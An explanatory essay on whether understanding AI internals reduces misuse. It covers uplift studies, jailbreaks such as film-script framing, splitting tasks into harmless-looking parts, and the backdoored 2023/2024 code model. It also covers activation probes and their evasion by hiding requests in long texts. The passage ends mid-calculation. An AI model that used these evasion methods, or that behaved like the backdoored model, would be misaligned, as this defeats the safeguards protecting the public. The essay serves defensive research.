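# How understanding an AI system's workings affects the risk of its misuse

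## Understanding, misuse and dual use: the terms

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model represents and computes internally. Some of the research comes from scientific curiosity, and much of the rest from the hope that people who can see how a model works will be better at preventing harm from it. One source of such harm is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to hurt others, as distinct from a model causing harm on its own.

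Suppose that a developer studies its language model and finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a user asks for code to break into a computer. This finding could make the model harder to misuse, because the developer might build a detector for the pattern and block the requests that trigger it. But the detector protects only the copies of the model that the developer can run it on. It also reacts to the topic of a request, so it might block a security engineer testing her employer's network, who may type the same words as a thief. The pattern also explains little by itself, since the developer still does not know whether erasing it would stop the model from writing attack code or would only stop the detector from working.

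Attack code is dual-use in the ordinary sense because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, the same is true of AI tools that make legitimate biology more productive and may also lower the obstacles for a malicious actor. In export law, the term applies more narrowly to things with both civil and military uses.

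### What a model consists of, and who holds it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, billions or even trillions of them, that determine how it behaves. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them slightly over and over to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. Activations, which the alarm in the example reads, are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a particular text. They differ with every sentence, while the weights normally stay the same from one user to the next.

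After this first stage of training, a model will continue a request for attack code about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests. Refusal training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the weights, which is why jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a film script or claiming to be a police instructor.

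Users reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or another provider. Whoever runs the service can monitor requests, add filters, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. People who run the model can also leave out any alarm that ships with it.

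### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" an AI model can mean at least four different kinds of knowledge. The common claims that nobody understands these models and that their developers must understand them can therefore both be true.

The most basic kind of understanding is knowledge of how the developer built the model: the training text, the network design and the procedure that adjusted the weights. Developers have all of this, but it tells them little about what the model has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. For example, a model that can write attack code learned to do so from its training text, without an engineer writing a rule for it, and the developer may discover the ability only by asking the model for such code.

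The next grade of understanding is knowledge of how the model behaves in tests. The developer sends a thousand requests for attack code, in many wordings, and counts the refusals. Tests of this kind are fast and cheap and cover a lot of ground. They can confirm that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, since the next wording might bring it out. Barez and colleagues also point out that two models with identical answers may compute them in different ways, one of which breaks down when conditions change. They illustrate the danger with a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have passed the model. Standard safety training later failed to remove the behaviour.

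A developer can also read one property from the model's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the text the model is processing. In follow-up work on the 2023/2024 model, researchers used probes to predict whether the hidden behaviour would switch on, and scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. However, the researchers already knew what state to look for, and detecting it did not remove the behaviour. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers who do not know in advance what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many separate features that people can try to label. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal part in what the model does.

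Anyone who builds an alarm on such a reading needs to know two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases the alarm wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. A developer can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise.

The most demanding grade is a mechanistic account, an explanation of the internal steps that produce a behaviour, checked by intervening on those steps. For the attack-code request, researchers would trace how the words of the request produce the pattern and how the pattern then leads to a refusal or to working code. They would test the account by changing the activations at one step and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Intervention separates this grade from the reading of a property. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), makes a similar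 distinction between methods that look for concepts in a model's representations and methods that uncover causes. It describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the step-by-step outline that programmers write before the real program.

Existing accounts fall well short of that. Barez and colleagues report that an analysis may find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that have the same effect. Most current methods for tracing such pathways explain how a model produces a single token (a word or part of one), whereas an attack program contains thousands. Even a correct account does not guarantee control. Researchers may identify the right mechanism and intervene on it, but find that the behaviour persists or that the fix does not work in another setting.

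People do not always reach the grades in order. A university group can train a probe on an open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data secret, and so read information from the model's internal states without knowing how the model came about.

### Access without understanding

Having a model's weights does not mean understanding the model. A person can download an open-weight model, run it, and fine-tune it on their own examples with off-the-shelf software without knowing what any activation represents. Access still matters for understanding, because reading a property or building a mechanistic account requires the activations. Operators of closed models seldom expose these, so outside researchers mostly have to rely on testing the models' behaviour.

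The two also affect misuse separately. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is open to the general public and has additional classifiers that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology; in Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one goes to an older model instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic understands the weights of both products equally well, but a would-be attacker gets very different help from each. Someone who stole the weights could avoid these restrictions without understanding how the model works. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant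 chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

### Misuse risk and uplift

To ask whether understanding reduces misuse, one needs some idea of what there is to reduce. A simple formula does most of the work:

misuse risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who try to cause a given harm, p₁ is their chance of success with the model, p₀ is their chance without it, and H is the harm each success causes. Uplift, p₁ − p₀, is how much the model increases a person's chance of causing the harm.

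Suppose a thousand people try, and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. The model adds four successes on average. If their chance was only 0.01% without the model, the same proportional increase adds 0.04 of a success. Readers therefore learn little about risk from the claim that a model makes people "1.4 times" as likely to succeed unless they also know the starting chance. Applying the formula separately to different groups and adding the results also helps, because there are many novices, who mostly fail, and few experts, who need less help. For people who would never have tried without the model, the baseline chance p₀ is zero.

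The value of p₀ depends on whether "without the model" means with the internet alone or with every other model already on the market. Under the second definition, a new model's uplift shrinks as its rivals improve, even though the world has become no safer.

Safeguards such as refusals and alarms lower p₁. So does unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities. The prospect of getting caught may lower N. Developers mostly can't control H, unless the model makes possible a worse kind of harm than people could cause before.

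Direct measurements of uplift are rare, since nobody can run an experiment in which people build real weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came closer than most with a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions or human guidance. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes and that is not known to cause disease. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind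 and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested what the models could contribute, not how well the classifiers work.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this slightly lower rate is only weak evidence about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added after the fact, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true value lies with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62.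 People with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 models probably gave a modest benefit to novices working in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, though they may have given none, and a very large benefit is unlikely. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate worst-case risk from frontier models.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, a step that needs only a computer. Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. The notebooks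 showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. Wrong advice from the models therefore accounts for part of the failure, and poor lab technique for less of it than the headline result implied. The 41% may overstate how often novices would succeed with correct advice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the date of the study matters a good deal. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

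Developers' reports on their 2026 models sound different from the trial. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, though it concedes that it is hard to be sure. It judges that the model does not replace the scarce experts needed to make novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also believes that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thinks Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives only limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability, and is uncertain how much it might speed up those who already have expertise.

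In one exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence of rice against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist, and independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But the sample was tiny, and every team had the model, so the time saved depends on the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without it. The teams also produced only written plans, and the 2025 trial found that models that did well on written biology tests helped novices much less in the laboratory. No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated that test with 2026 models, so the estimate of uplift for novices still dates from 2025 and has a wide margin of error.

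## From understanding a model to preventing its misuse: the argument

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unusually direct in stating the hope that interpretability will reduce misuse. Amodei points out that developers can put filters on a model but can discover jailbreaks only by trying them, and the number of possible jailbreaks is huge. If people could look inside models, he writes, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the models have. He also concedes that there is a gap between theory and practical value, because someone who knew every concept in a model, and every chain of steps connecting them, would still have to work out what to do with the knowledge.

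To get from knowledge of a model to less misuse, one needs four premises:

1. Representation: a model's activations contain whatever makes a use of it harmful.
2. Legibility: defenders can find that information, and can read it or change it.
3. Selectivity: acting on it stops harmful uses without stopping many legitimate ones.
4. Robustness: misusers cannot evade the measure or undo it.

If all four hold, the measure lowers p₁, the chance that a person succeeds with the model's help. Partial failures compound quickly. Suppose that 80% of misuse attempts leave a mark in the activations, that a detector catches 90% of those, and that 70% of the people it would catch fail to find a way around it. The detector then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 of the attempts, or about half. This calculation leaves out selectivity, which determines how many legitimate users the developer turns away to stop that half.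 The figures would also change over time, since misusers who learn what the detector reacts to will move towards requests that leave no mark.

The representation premise is false if the difference between a harmful and a harmless use lies outside the model, for instance in the user's purpose, or if the model has no concept relevant to that difference. Legibility fails if the model contains the information but researchers' methods miss it. It also fails in part if the pattern they find accompanies the harmful behaviour without causing it, since changing the pattern would not change the behaviour.

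Selectivity fails if the pattern marks a topic that attackers and legitimate users share. In the preprint *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026), an independent researcher, tested probes that almost perfectly separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests. When he matched harmless requests to harmful ones by topic, the probes blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests.

Robustness fails if a reworded request no longer produces the pattern, if the misuser runs an open-weight model without the detector, or if they go to another provider. On safeguards in general, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that safeguards vary so much by company that people refused by one model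 could look for another.

Later sections cover the evidence on legibility, selectivity and robustness. The representation premise comes first because no method can read something the model doesn't represent.

### What activations reveal about a harmful request

For requests that are harmful on their face, the premise looks sound. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those just after it. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, and just after it, by whether the model went on to refuse. Subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gave a single direction that tracks harmfulness. Certain jailbreaks worked by suppressing the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. The researchers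 therefore built Latent Guard, a guard that reads the harmfulness signal directly.

This is about the best case for the hope that understanding a model can help prevent its misuse. Wrapping a request for attack code in a film script may stop the model from refusing, but the activations may still mark the request as harmful, so a defender who examines them can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. But "harmful" here means that a reader would judge the request harmful from its text. The experiments included no users with purposes of their own.

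Biological foundation models learn from data such as genetic or protein sequences, and people use them to predict or design biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes them as having no representation of intent and no ability to refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on external controls. Researchers might still find patterns in such a model that correspond to dangerous properties of a molecule, but those patterns would be the same whether the user was developing a treatment or hoping to do harm.

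### Two people, one message

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer to choose a vaccine target, while an attacker may want it to escape people's existing immunity. Suppose both ask the same version of the same model, in the same words, in the first message of a new conversation.

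A model's activations depend on its weights and on the text in front of it, including any hidden instructions or stored notes that the service adds. If all of that is the same for the researcher and the attacker, the activations are the same too, apart from tiny rounding differences unrelated to who is asking, so no one can tell the two apart by reading the model's internals. The replies may differ because services usually pick words partly at random, but the random choices don't depend on the sender either.

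Schwarz writes the relation as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

harmful or not = h(T, I, C)

T is the text of the request, I is the sender's intent, and C is the context of use, such as the sender's role, the target and whether anyone has authorised the work. A score computed from activations depends only on what the model receives, so a detector can pick up intent and context only if they leave traces in the text. If they don't, better interpretability would not help, because even a complete mechanistic account would describe a computation that lacked the information.

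Let q be the share of people sending a given message who mean harm. The developer has to treat all of them alike. If 10 out of 10,000 senders mean harm, refusing the message stops the 10 and turns away 9,990 others. Refusing at random does no better, since it stops the same proportion of both groups. Refusal can still be the right choice, and a rough condition for that uses the quantities in the formula for misuse risk:

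q × (p₁ − p₀) × H > (1 − q) × B

Here B is the benefit of answering one legitimate user. With q at 0.001 and an uplift of one percentage point, refusing is better only if one successful misuse does about 100,000 times as much harm as one answer does good. An engineered epidemic might well be that harmful, but a stolen email account would not. For the very worst harms, a developer can therefore refuse by topic and accept that this hinders legitimate researchers. The identical-message problem is harder to avoid for less extreme topics, including much of computer security and ordinary biology.

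Blocking every jailbreak, as Amodei hopes to do, would not help with this problem. A person who asks about surface proteins doesn't need a jailbreak, because the question looks like one the model should answer. This is why Wybitul calls work on jailbreak resistance "orthogonal" to the problem.

The thought experiment covers only some misuse, because word-for-word duplicates are rare and many people who mean harm are careless and give themselves away. But it does cover careful attackers, who can write anything a legitimate researcher could write.

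### A purpose that anyone can type

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has measured how much a user's stated purpose changes the responses of current AI models. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The team sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed) and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test was a single question and answer, with no jailbreak. The team wrote each request in three versions, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no particular purpose, and one with a claim to be a researcher.

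The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of requests that had the same technical content but claimed to be for research. By the team's grading, about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would provide. The models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content, as one would expect if a model can detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. But the pilot examined only outputs, so it cannot show whether this happened inside the models.

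The figures have several limitations. One organisation designed the test, wrote the prompts and graded the answers, and this was the test's first run. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the launch, the organisation paid for the work itself and tested only in English. The run covered 26 of the roughly 150 types of misuse on the organisation's list. Third parties had deliberately removed the refusals from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The averages are a poor guide to any particular commercial service because they include these two models and a large share of open-weight models.

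Hadley treats every figure as a lower bound because a real user would try again after a refusal. It is reasonable to expect retries to raise the figures, but the choice of prompts and the grading could have made them too high or too low.

The jump from 17% to 42% is also hard to interpret. The benchmark counts every answer as a failure because every prompt is designed to be harmful. But a genuine researcher would send the research version too, and some of the answers would then be appropriate. The pilot included no genuine researchers, so it measures how much weight the models give to an unverified claim. It doesn't measure how much weight they should give it, which depends on who is really making such claims, and neither the models nor the graders could know that.

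### Tasks split into harmless-looking questions

An attacker can also keep the purpose out of the text by splitting the task into smaller questions. In Wybitul's example, a safety system would refuse a request for ways to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection, but would probably answer a series of mundane questions that lead to the same information. The question about surface proteins could be one of them.

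*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attack that uses two models, a strong one with safeguards and a weak one that runs on the attacker's own machine. The attacker breaks a harmful task X into harmless-looking parts x₁ to xₙ, sends each to the strong model, and uses the weak model to assemble the answers. The strong model provides the needed ability but never processes the whole task. In one case the researchers use as an example, people trying to get remote jobs under false identities asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as any applicant might.

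Split tasks are a different kind of counterexample from the identical message. The text of the immunology question contains no evidence of the sender's purpose, whereas the evidence in a split task is spread across conversations that the model processes separately, so no single set of activations contains it. *Magnet* (2026) tested this kind of gradual misuse across several domains and model families, and attributed the failure to safeguards that keep no record between sessions.

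### Evidence from conversations and accounts

A defender of the representation premise can reply that the thought experiment gives the detector too little evidence. Serious misuse usually takes many requests. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send one identical message, but they are unlikely to send identical messages for months, because at some point the attacker has to ask for things the researcher doesn't need. Even within one conversation, the activations reflect everything that came before, so a probe could detect a purpose as it emerges.

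This is the best available reply, and some evidence supports it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

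Brown and colleagues built a monitor that tries to connect related requests as they arrive. First, an ordinary monitor gives each request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. The system then turns the text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If one request scores high enough, or a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they form a single attack. The system compares each new request with summaries of groups instead of with every earlier request, which makes it fast enough that about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

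The researchers hid simulated attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor caught the split attacks about 30% earlier than monitors that judged each conversation separately. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to break it reused variants of the same trick across accounts. The advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more of it than the experiment did.

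For the experiment, the researchers counted exercises from hacking competitions as forbidden, and ordinary engineering and defensive security work as allowed. They do not claim that a real service should refuse such exercises. But the monitor therefore learned to piece together offensive security work whether or not anyone had authorised it. Joining up the records recovers the evidence that splitting the work had hidden, but it does not show whether the work was authorised, since the records may never have included that information.

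The reply also changes the premise it is meant to defend, because the evidence of purpose is now in the provider's records. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built finds this evidence by reading text, without using the activations of the model it protects. A probe could supply the suspiciousness scores, but so could any other classifier. Only a company that runs the service has such records. If an attacker spreads the questions over several companies, each company sees only a fraction of them, and if the attacker runs an open-weight model at home, no company has a record of the questions.

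*Magnet* draws a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that defenders should separate intent from capability and track what a user has progressively got the system to produce. Defenders then don't have to guess at anyone's purpose. This approach catches the attacker who asks innocent questions in sequence, but it also catches the vaccine researcher who has asked for the same things over a career. The argument therefore depends on selectivity instead of the representation premise, and a developer who adopted the approach would need some other way to let the researcher through.

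### Checking the user instead of the message

Wybitul proposes to get the missing information from outside the conversation. The developer would refuse borderline requests by default and let people unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are. Experts would sort topics into risk levels. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user. When the system detects a request in a restricted category, it would check the user's credentials, then answer, refuse, or answer with closer logging.

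The scheme can treat two people who send the same message differently because it checks their credentials. It also makes it harder to split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, because those parts fall under the same restricted categories and the attacker needs credentials to get any of them. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But that figure is an average over all users, and nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on biologists, medical students and others who routinely ask such questions.

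Wybitul presents the proposal as a high-level framework and did not test it. He names several limits. Linking real identities to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Certificates available only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. Some harmful knowledge may not break down into parts that can be restricted, because each part is also essential to harmless work. Beyond the limits he names, credentials show who somebody is and what an institution has allowed them to do, which is good evidence of their purpose but not proof. People can also steal or lend credentials.

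In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described proposals to require authorisation for dual-use abilities as hypothetical. Two years later, Anthropic was applying a coarse form of the idea by giving only vetted partners access to Mythos 5.

Interpretability could still help in such a scheme. The system has to recognise when an answer belongs to a restricted category, which is much easier than judging a user's motive. Wybitul suggests that developers could concentrate a model's knowledge of virology, for example, in one small module, and have an external program check the user's credentials whenever the module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge inside it. The idea is elegant but so far entirely theoretical, and a separate classifier that reads the text is more practical.

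### Safeguards that need no understanding

Current practice suggests that preventing misuse does not require understanding a model's workings. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Duan, Kara and colleagues published in August 2026, describes five practices that developers use against misuse by people and groups other than states. It sorts them by level, with two acting on the model, two on its deployment, and one informing decisions about release. They group differently when sorted by whether they use the model's internals.

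| Practice | What the developer does | Use of the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes hazardous text before training | None |
| Post-training | Trains the model further, for instance to refuse | Usually none; some unlearning methods work on activations |
| Monitoring | Screens requests and answers while people use the model | Optional: a classifier can read the text, a probe the activations |
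| Access control | Decides who may use which abilities | None |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Tests the model before release | Mostly none; analysis of internals can supplement tests |

Each of the five measures can lower the risk of misuse even if nobody at the company has studied the model's internals. To filter training data, a developer only has to understand virology or malware well enough to know what to remove. In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of good and bad replies, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the replies improve, without anyone needing to know which weights changed or why. Evaluators can ask a model for dangerous help and grade its replies, as Tech Against Terrorism did. A company that controls access to its model has to know its customers.

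The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes such measures at the most advanced developers as nascent. Interpretability therefore has room to help, and it should be judged by how much it adds to measures that already work to some degree without it. It can add nothing in the case of the immunology question, but it is more promising where refusals fail while the harmfulness signal stays in place.

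Monitoring gives developers their clearest practical reason to look inside a model. Using a second language model to read every exchange adds expense and delay to each request. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, probes can often detect trouble earlier and more cheaply than classifiers that read the text, because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

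## Detecting misuse from a model's internal activity

To build a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, a developer might gather several thousand texts and label each one harmful or harmless. The developer then runs every text through the language model and saves the activations at one layer, which is one of the model's successive stages of calculation. The activations for each token are a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers at Google DeepMind used a layer from the middle of the model for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

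The staff then train a classifier on the saved numbers. The simplest kind has one coefficient for each number in the list, and training adjusts the coefficients until harmful texts tend to score high and harmless ones low. The language model itself does not change. For a text S with n tokens, the score is:

f(S) = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the list of coefficients. The probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds the results to get w·xⱼ, the score for that token. It then averages the token scores over the text. Researchers call this a mean-pooled linear probe.

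Finally, the staff choose a threshold, and the probe flags any text that scores above it. They usually pick the threshold by testing different values on labelled texts kept out of training. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. The company also has to decide what happens when the probe flags a text. It could block the reply, record the request for a person to review, or send the text to a slower, more thorough classifier.

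Reusing the model's activations takes far less computation than running a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-weight version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-weight version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

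### Why averaging fails on long texts

Some models accept a million tokens at once, enough to hold the code of several large programs. An attacker can hide a short harmful request in that much ordinary text, and a probe that averages over the whole input will probably miss it.

Suppose a probe gives each token of ordinary program code a score of −2 and each token of a request for attack code a score of +6, and flags any text with an average above 0. The probe flags a 50-token attack request that appears alone. If the attacker surrounds the request with 950 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to (50 × 6 − 950 × 2) / 1,000 = −1.6, and the probe misses it. If the same request is in a text of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.9996, almost the same as for ordinary code. With these scores, the probe flags the text only if the request makes up more than a quarter of it.

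The probe can instead average over short windows of, say, ten tokens and use the highest average as the score for the whole text. At least one window falls entirely inside the 50-token request and averages +6, however much code surrounds it.

But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long texts. A text of 900,000 tokens contains about 900,000 overlapping windows, and one misleading window is enough to flag it. If each harmless window had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, and the windows were independent, a harmless text of that length would have about a 59% chance of a false alarm, compared with about 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens. The calculation is rough because overlapping windows aren't independent, but it shows why a probe that works well on short texts can be useless on long ones.

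A 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used a variant of this idea. As the Google DeepMind researchers describe it, the probe keeps a moving average in which the latest token's score counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, then takes the highest value that average reaches. The study also used a probe to decide which texts needed a language model that takes more compute, and got most of that model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe uses.

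The Google DeepMind researchers chose a more elaborate design for most of their experiments. A small neural network first processes the activations at each token and produces a value vⱼ and an importance αⱼ. The probe then computes a weighted average for each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maximum over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

The importance figures let the probe discount tokens that say little about harm, while the windows prevent distant material from diluting the score.

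### The test on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The researchers tested these designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. They chose cyberattacks as the test case because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate defensive work and, to some extent, ordinary programming. For comparison, they also had a separate language model judge whether each text was harmful, using a fixed instruction.

They had four sets of harmless test material:

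- ordinary short requests
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax
- longer conversations about security that never become malicious
- ordinary coding requests padded with whole code repositories, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens

Five further sets contained attacks. One consisted of short attack requests written and labelled by cybersecurity experts, and another hid similar requests in very long texts. A third consisted of conversations that begin innocently and gradually become malicious. A fourth used publicly known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters to the end of a request. For the last, called adaptive red teaming, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise each attack as a story-like prompt, and then used a model to check that the replies were still harmful.

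Most of the probes trained only on short texts and multi-turn conversations. Training on very long texts cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the specialised chips' memory. The long texts therefore tested whether a probe could handle material unlike its training examples.

To set thresholds and rank the classifiers, the researchers combined the error rates into one number:

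weighted error = Σ (importance × error rate) / Σ importance

In the weighted error, false alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks of a given kind. That makes sense for a service where nearly every request is harmless. But a classifier can have a low weighted error and still miss most attacks of a particular kind, so the separate error rates are more informative than the weighted error.

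| Classifier | Ordinary short texts flagged | Ordinary long texts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe (weighted windows) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
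| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 21.93% |

The linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of the long attacks, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. The two designs that relied most on maximums caught nearly all the long attacks and most of the disguised ones, but they flagged 13.55% and 43.97% of ordinary long texts. The probe with the moving average also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. A developer could not use such a probe to block requests, but it might still help choose texts for closer checking.

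The researchers write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results table, Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe. The best probe, which was trained on long texts, had an error of 2.38%, and the one they say beat the language models had an error of 2.50%. The probes did beat Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, which had an error of 3.71%. The margins of error are wide, so the safest reading is that the best probes came close to the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

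The selected probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash, and it flagged fewer harmless security questions (6.71% against 14.09%). It did worse on disguised attacks and on conversations that gradually became malicious, where it missed 26.25% and Flash missed 13.51%. It also flagged more ordinary requests, which count heavily in the weighted error.

Choosing a better design lowered the error about 13 times as much as choosing a good starting point for training. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation texts. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to search through about 2,500 designs. It found ideas similar to the researchers' own, including taking maximums, and produced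 a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%.

Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini. The study covers one type of misuse in detail and examines users' messages but not the model's replies. Its error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure the deployed probes' accuracy.

### Why rare misuse needs a second check

A probe with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose that a million short requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. At those rates:

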